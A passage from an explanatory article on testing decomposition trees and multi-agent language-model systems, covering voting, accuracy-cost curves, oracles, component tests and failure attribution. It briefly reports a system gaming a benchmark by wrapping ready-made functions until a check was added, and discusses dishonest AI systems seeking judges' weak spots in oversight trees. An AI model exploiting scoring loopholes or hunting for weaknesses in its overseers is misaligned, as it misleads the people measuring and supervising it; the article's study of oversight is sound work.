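Voting also works only if mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Meyerson and colleagues had the model attempt 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run they also threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of faulty reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

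Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single-step agents on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt explained how to solve the puzzle. These are the success rates for the model o4-mini:

| Checkers per side | Moves | One step per agent | With voting | With lookahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
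| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Adding votes lowers accuracy on those moves, as it does on any question that workers usually get wrong.

In the lookahead method, agents predict eight moves instead of one whenever the votes disagree, and the system combines predictions that started from different positions. Pushkin and Abbé found that a model could often get a hard move right if it started from an earlier position. One-move subtasks were too small to allow this. Lookahead used almost five times as many tokens as voting at 13 checkers, but extra votes would probably not have made voting succeed.

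Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as losing a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The disks in Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, have different numbers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test this. If they are right, a small change in notation could determine whether decomposition works.

The Hanoi result shows that mistakes don't have to accumulate over a million steps. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended questions, because the researchers supplied the algorithm and the agents only carried it out. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish having insights from executing a plan. They tried letting agents divide up large multiplications themselves and call the results promising, but the experiment was preliminary.

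Handoffs were unusually easy as well. Each Hanoi agent passed on the position of every disk, which was all the next agent needed. Notes about a film review or a research plan could rarely be so complete. If each handoff had a 0.036 chance of causing a failure, as estimated in the ledger experiment, a chain with 100 handoffs would succeed less than 3% of the time even if every worker did their own step perfectly.

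### Comparing whole curves

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing programs and proofs that they are correct. A sequential agent writes a program and a proof, reads the error messages and tries again. The decomposed system splits the proof into smaller goals, gives them to separate agents and revises the program if an agent reports that its goal can't be proved. The proof checker Lean verifies the results. The table shows the share of tasks each system solved in two collections.

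| Model | Verina, sequential | Verina, decomposed | Clever, sequential | Clever, decomposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Decomposition beat the sequential system only with Gemini, and by only about two points. The decomposed system was allowed up to 1,024 turns per task and the sequential one 512, so decomposition's losses are stronger evidence than its small wins.

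The curves show that the decomposed system can use a large budget in a single attempt, because it keeps the goals it has already proved. With GPT-5 on Clever, giving more calls to one decomposed attempt was better than starting a second until the total reached 1,200 calls. For the sequential agent, a second attempt became the better choice after only 22 calls. The decomposed system was not the better one at any budget tested with GPT-5, but these results are a reason to try larger budgets. Gloeckle and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau over several orders of magnitude of computation.

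With Claude 4.5 Opus, the decomposed system also produced a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm, using 357 agents. People had first divided the algorithm into three parts, so this result mostly shows how well the system handles the levels below that initial split.

Researchers sometimes reduce a curve to one number, the area under it. In *AgentBalance*, Cai, Ning and Liu (2025) did this for several systems that design teams of agents. They plotted accuracy against cost, kept the best result available at each budget and connected these points with straight lines. All the curves started at zero and covered the same range of costs.

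Comparing areas under the accuracy-cost curve avoids choosing a single convenient budget, but the scale of the cost axis affects the ranking. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, AgentBalance was more accurate than its rival G-Designer at 3, 4 and 12 cents, while G-Designer was ahead by 0.06 points at 60 cents. G-Designer had the larger area, 1.885 against 1.880. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, an area of 1.88 means that the cost range extended to at least $1.88, so budgets up to 12 cents made up less than 7% of it. Plotting cost on a logarithmic scale gives every doubling of the budget the same weight.

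The area under the curve can also hide the trend. Suppose one method scores 60%, 70%, 75% and 76% as its budget doubles three times, and another scores 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The first has the larger area, even with budget on a logarithmic scale, but it has almost stopped improving, while the second still gains ten points with each doubling. This difference makes the second method more interesting for oversight, and it is visible only in the full curve.

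### Extending the curve

A rising accuracy curve may not continue beyond the largest tree anyone has run. On the checkers puzzle, o4-mini with voting solved 76% of the puzzles with 143 moves. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, it should have solved 72% of those with 168 moves and 69% of those with 195, but it solved 16% and 0% respectively. The larger puzzles contained kinds of moves that the smaller ones did not, such as moves with longer rows of identical checkers.

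Larger questions can differ from smaller ones in the same way. A longer document may contain contradictions that a short one doesn't, and a question that needs fifty facts may be vaguer than one that needs five. Experimenters can check for this by giving workers sub-questions from the large questions, along with correct answers to all the sub-questions below them. If workers make more mistakes on these than on sub-questions from smaller questions, a curve measured on the smaller questions is a poor guide to accuracy on the larger ones.

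Ceilings and floors distort curves too. A tree that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% gains less the second time, although it halves its errors both times. If the ground truth is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect tree will level off at 90%. In the ledger experiment, the chain's lead over the single agent shrank from 19 points at 20 transactions to 18 at 50 and 11 at 100. But the ratio of the chain's correct ledgers to the single agent's grew from 1.4 at 20 transactions to 4 at 50, and was undefined at 100 because the single agent got none right. Experimenters should decide beforehand which measure to use, and choose tasks on which neither system is close to 0% or 100%.

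A change in the scoring rules can also look like a trend. When Gloeckle and colleagues first tested the decomposed system with GPT-5 on Verina, it solved 75.1% of the tasks, often by wrapping a ready-made function in a few lines of code. After they added a check against this, the score was 51.9%. If larger budgets mainly give a system more chances to find such a loophole, its accuracy curve will rise even if its work doesn't improve.

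Researchers can choose which budgets to report, and a difference at one budget may be due to chance. If two methods are equally good, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Researchers should choose the budgets in advance, for instance by doubling each time, and publish all the results. They can also test whether the trend continues by using the results at smaller budgets to predict the result at the largest before running that experiment.

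## Testing parts of a tree before testing the whole

An accuracy curve can include only trees that finish. In 2019, one of Ought's trees ran for more than two months without producing a final answer.

The tree came from a game about music reviews. The root question was what a reviewer for the website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review, and had to choose between answers from two experts who had read it all. One expert was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The malicious expert could argue almost anything, but neither expert could lie about quotations from the review or where they appeared in it.

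The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question started a new round of the game, in which a different judge had to work out which expert's reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

If every judge above the bottom level asked all six questions, a tree of depth 3 would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 decisions. The unfinished tree had only 42 sub-questions, but 22 participants worked on 195 assignments in it, or about 4.5 per question. Ought called this tree an extreme example. Nobody chose an answer to the root question, so the work gave no evidence about whether the judges' strategy led to the truth.

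Good strategies had not emerged from play either, and Ought concluded it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on such questions. It also found that careless mistakes could let the malicious expert win. Its remedy was to have several people do the same sub-task and vote, which makes each tree even more expensive.

### Making trees finish

Oracles save work by answering the sub-questions that Ought expected to learn least from. In the 121-node tree with three sub-questions per node, if oracles answer two of every three, the workers work through only 5 nodes and the oracles answer 8 questions.

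Using oracles in place of subtrees assumes that somebody can tell in advance which branches would have gone well. It also assumes that an oracle's answers are about as good as a real subtree's, but they may be better. Suppose that real subtrees are right 80% of the time and a worker needs three correct sub-answers. The worker gets all three 51% of the time from subtrees, but 80% of the time if oracles supply two of them correctly. Oracles may also give extra information. When asked only whether anybody had built a pykrete boat, an oracle who has read the Habakkuk article may also say that the boat was small.

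Experimenters can hold oracles to the same length limit as workers and run a random sample of the skipped subtrees in full. If the sampled subtrees give the right answer 80% of the time, experimenters can have the oracles give wrong answers 20% of the time.

Ought's Most Interesting Branch rule reduces the number of decisions even further. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A tree of depth 3 then needs 4 decisions instead of 259. Ought had already noticed that factored generation closely resembles factored evaluation once oracles answer most questions and an adversary chooses which branches to expand. This was one of its reasons for switching to evaluation.

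A judge's accuracy on a contested branch is closer to the worst case than to the average across branches. Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time on five branches and 60% of the time on a sixth. On a branch chosen at random, the judge is right 92% of the time. But a malicious expert who knows where the weak spot is will push for the sixth branch, while the honest expert will push for the branch where the deception is easiest to see. The result depends on which branch they settle on and on how well the malicious expert knows the judge's weaknesses. For oversight, a figure near 60% is more useful than the average, because a dishonest AI system would also look for the weak spot, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary tree gives the right answer.

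The rule also works only if a single path can expose a false answer. That is true of the argument from the *MythBusters* boat, which has one bad step. But if an argument rests on ten slightly doubtful steps, the honest expert has to concede nine to contest the tenth, and the judge may reasonably accept the whole argument.

Ought next planned to test strategies on single-layer trees, in which a judge asks questions and gets answers but there are no further levels. It then ran its movie-review study, which used shallow trees built in advance. A single layer is quick to finish, but experimenters have to assume that a strategy that works on one layer will also work on several.

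They can check part of this assumption. Let a be the chance that a judge chooses correctly when the crucial sub-answer is right, and b the chance when it is wrong. If these rates are the same at every level, and p_d is the accuracy of a tree of depth d with one contested branch, then

p_(d+1) = a·p_d + b(1 − p_d).

Suppose that judges choose correctly 95% of the time when their sub-answers are right (a), and that judges at the bottom of the tree are also right 95% of the time. If judges never choose correctly after a wrong sub-answer (b = 0), accuracy falls to 74% at depth 5 and 57% at depth 10. If b is 30%, accuracy never falls below about 86%. A single-layer test in which every sub-answer is right measures only a, so experimenters should also give some judges wrong sub-answers to measure b.

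### Replacing one part at a time

When trees give wrong answers, experimenters can look for the faulty part by replacing one part with a correct version and measuring how much the final score rises.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested the effect of fixing each component of a system that writes captions for images. One component lists the objects and activities in the image, another turns the words into possible captions, and a third picks the best caption. The researchers paid crowd workers to correct one component's output, ran the remaining components on the corrected version, and had workers rate the new captions. Fixing the three components improved the results by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The system's designers had assumed that improving the word list would help more than improving the final choice.

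In a decomposition tree, someone who has read the whole text can replace the worker who writes the sub-questions. To replace the sub-answers, an oracle should answer the questions the worker actually asked, even if they were poor. Recombination is harder to replace fairly, because an expert who has read the text could ignore the sub-answers and give the correct final answer. The replacement should therefore be a skilled person who has seen only what the original worker saw.

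Suppose that separate tests of a one-layer tree find a success rate of 0.9 for decomposition, 0.95 for each of four leaves and 0.9 for recombination. If the tree needs every part to succeed and the parts fail independently, its expected score is

0.9 × 0.95⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

| Part replaced with a correct version | Predicted score | Predicted gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.66 | – |
| Decomposition | 0.73 | 0.07 |
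| All four leaf answers | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Recombination | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The leaves offer the largest gain because there are four of them, even though each is more reliable than the other parts. But suppose the experimenters run the whole tree and it scores 0.50.

### What a gap could mean

The gap of 16 points could be due to chance. With 50 whole trees, 50 tests each of decomposition and recombination, and 200 tests of leaves, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 18 points. With 200 of each, it is about 12 points.

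If chance is not the reason, the component tests may have used easier inputs than the tree produces. Leaf workers who score 95% on clear questions written by an expert may score 89% on the vague ones that real workers write, and that alone would lower the prediction to 0.51. *Atlas* (2026), a method for choosing models for the stages of an AI system, has the same problem. Total running time is easy to predict by adding the times of the stages (12, 38 and 385 milliseconds make about 435), but accuracy is harder to predict because the same model can answer correctly when an earlier stage supplies strong evidence and fail when the evidence is weak.

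A component test may also reward the wrong thing. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one machine-learning model can make a later model worse, even after the later one is retrained. For instance, an image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may represent all dogs alike, which makes it less useful to a later model that identifies breeds. Similarly, a leaf test that scores only whether an answer is correct could favour short answers that omit what the next worker needs.

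Hard root questions that make every part fail at once would raise the score above the prediction, so they can't explain the gap. If the failures cluster in a few trees, the other trees have fewer, and more trees succeed than the formula predicts. The score can also exceed the prediction if a worker notices that a sub-answer is wrong, or if two mistakes cancel out. If the root question has only two possible answers, failed trees will be right about half the time by luck. The prediction would then be 0.83, and a score of 0.50 would be no better than guessing.

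To find the cause, experimenters can repeat the component tests with messages recorded from the failed trees. If leaf workers do badly on the recorded questions but well on the expert's, the questions are the problem. Experimenters should also try replacing two parts together. Nushi and colleagues note that when two components depend closely on each other, fixing either alone may not help, while fixing both could help a lot. Fixing one component can even make the final output worse. In one case, workers removed the word "computer", which a captioning system had wrongly listed for an image. The component that writes captions then rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as too unlikely and described a person instead.

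### A pipeline whose stages worked separately

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared component tests with end-to-end tests on a real scientific task. Coding agents had to turn videos of fruit flies into a statistical test of whether activating certain neurons changed how the flies walked. The task has seven stages. The agents could reliably do several of them separately, but none ever passed the body-tracking stage, which follows each fly through the video. The table gives scores for the final stage, averaged over three trials. A score of 1 is a pass.

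| Test of the final stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separately | 1.000 | 0.733 |
| As part of the whole pipeline | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Pipeline with correct body tracking | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Pipeline with correct results from all earlier stages | 0.933 | 0.833 |

Correcting the body tracking made almost no difference, although it had seemed the most likely cause of the loss. The tracking may still have been inadequate, because other broken stages between it and the final result could have hidden the benefit of correcting it. Correcting all the earlier stages together recovered most of the loss. An experimenter who corrected only one stage at a time might have concluded that no earlier stage mattered.

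Some stages also got worse in the full pipeline even though the researchers scored them independently of the earlier results. The agents trained simpler models than when they had only one stage to do, and nearly half of their submitted models for two stages did not follow the required format. A component test could not have revealed this, because the cause was having to do the other stages as well. The same agent did all seven stages, so these failures are not evidence against trees of separate workers, who might have avoided them. With only three trials per agent, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

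### Tracing individual failures

Ought later used a similar approach to improve programs made of many language-model calls. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Divide the task into a few steps that a model can do.
2. Run the program on examples with known answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each wrong answer, inspect what went into and came out of every step, and find the one that failed.
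5. Improve that step, for instance by dividing it further or adding examples, and return to step 2.

They built a viewer for the inspection, called ICE, which records all the calls in a tree and lets a developer open any of them. The tasks were questions about research papers, and the table shows accuracy on examples the researchers set aside for testing.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
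| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The original program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from it. On the question about sticking to the treatment, it made 64 errors. In 51 of them, it said the paper didn't mention the subject when it did, and Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 to the choice of paragraph.

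They then used an oracle to choose the paragraphs and left the answering step unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, leaving about 31 errors. Only 13 of the original errors were of other kinds, so the answering step must have failed in many cases even with the right paragraphs. Tracing finds the earliest failure in each tree, and substitution can reveal a later one. An experimenter who relied on tracing alone would have expected a better paragraph picker to remove about 80% of the errors, when it could remove only about half.

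The new placebo program classified each trial both from descriptions of its treatment groups and from its individual paragraphs, but ICE also showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraphs. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time, so the decomposition had little advantage over it for this question.

These scores are out of date, because the main model could take in only about 4,000 tokens and current models can read a whole paper at once. The procedure is still useful, but it requires known answers and a developer with time to read the records.

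### Models that look for the faulty step

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether models could find the faulty step in the logs of failed agent teams. The best model on short logs, which averaged nine steps, was GPT-5.6 Terra, which found the right step in 52% of them. On longer logs, which averaged 29 steps, the best result was 39%, from Opus 4.8. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%. A model may therefore be more useful for finding which kind of worker fails than for finding the exact node.

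Part of the difficulty is that people don't agree on the right step either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts annotated 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code.

Definitions of the failure step also differ. In the Habakkuk tree, suppose a leaf worker reports only that "they built a boat", and the worker above accepts this without asking about its size. Under one common definition, the failure step is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is the leaf worker's report. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The worker above could still have asked another question, so by this definition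 the failure comes later.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by testing each suspected cause. A model guesses which step caused a failure and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The system then reruns from there three times. On two sets of general research tasks, 18% of the reruns succeeded, and on an easier set 28% did. Asking the system to criticise and revise its final answer fixed none of the 26 failures on which the researchers tried it.

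The reruns also showed that several different edits can repair the same failure, so a failure often has no single cause. On the easier set, the reruns confirmed 22 of 63 suspicions, partly confirmed 8 and refuted 15. Results for the other 18 were inconclusive, as were most results on the harder sets, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction.

An experimenter who borrows this method should also rerun failed trees without any edit. Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three edited reruns succeed. A tree that gets a question right 30% of the time will pass that test 22% of the time even without an edit.

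### Which tests to run first

Testing a component takes much less work than running whole trees. The one-layer tree in the example takes six pieces of work, so comparing two versions of the recombination instructions by running 50 whole trees with each would take 600. If experimenters instead save 50 sets of sub-answers and have workers combine each set under both versions, the comparison takes 100. It is also more precise, because both versions get the same inputs. For trees of 121 nodes, running whole trees would take more than 12,000 pieces of work, while the component test would still take 100.

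Only an end-to-end test includes the interactions between parts and the messages that real workers write. It is also the only fair test against an opponent. Leaf workers may be right 95% of the time on average but only 70% on one kind of question, and a malicious expert will try to make the whole tree depend on that kind. Component averages therefore can't show whether a tree can supervise a dishonest system.

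A sensible order starts with running a few small whole trees to collect realistic messages, not to estimate accuracy. The experimenters can then test the leaves on those messages. If workers can't answer the smallest questions, as with GPT-3 on MathQA, there is no point in continuing until they can. The next step is to test recombination by giving workers both right and wrong sub-answers to combine. Decomposition comes last because testing it requires the other two parts to be reliable, so an oracle can answer the workers' questions and a reliable person can combine the answers.

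Next, the experimenters run complete single-layer trees and compare their score with the prediction from the parts. If the two are close, the experimenters can add levels one at a time, using oracles on some branches and running a random sample of those branches in full. They should introduce malicious experts and contested branches only after honest trees work, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the opponent or ordinary mistakes caused a failure. The last test is a set of complete trees on new questions, with the method fixed beforehand. It can be small if the earlier tests have gone well, but it needs enough trees to detect a gap that would matter.
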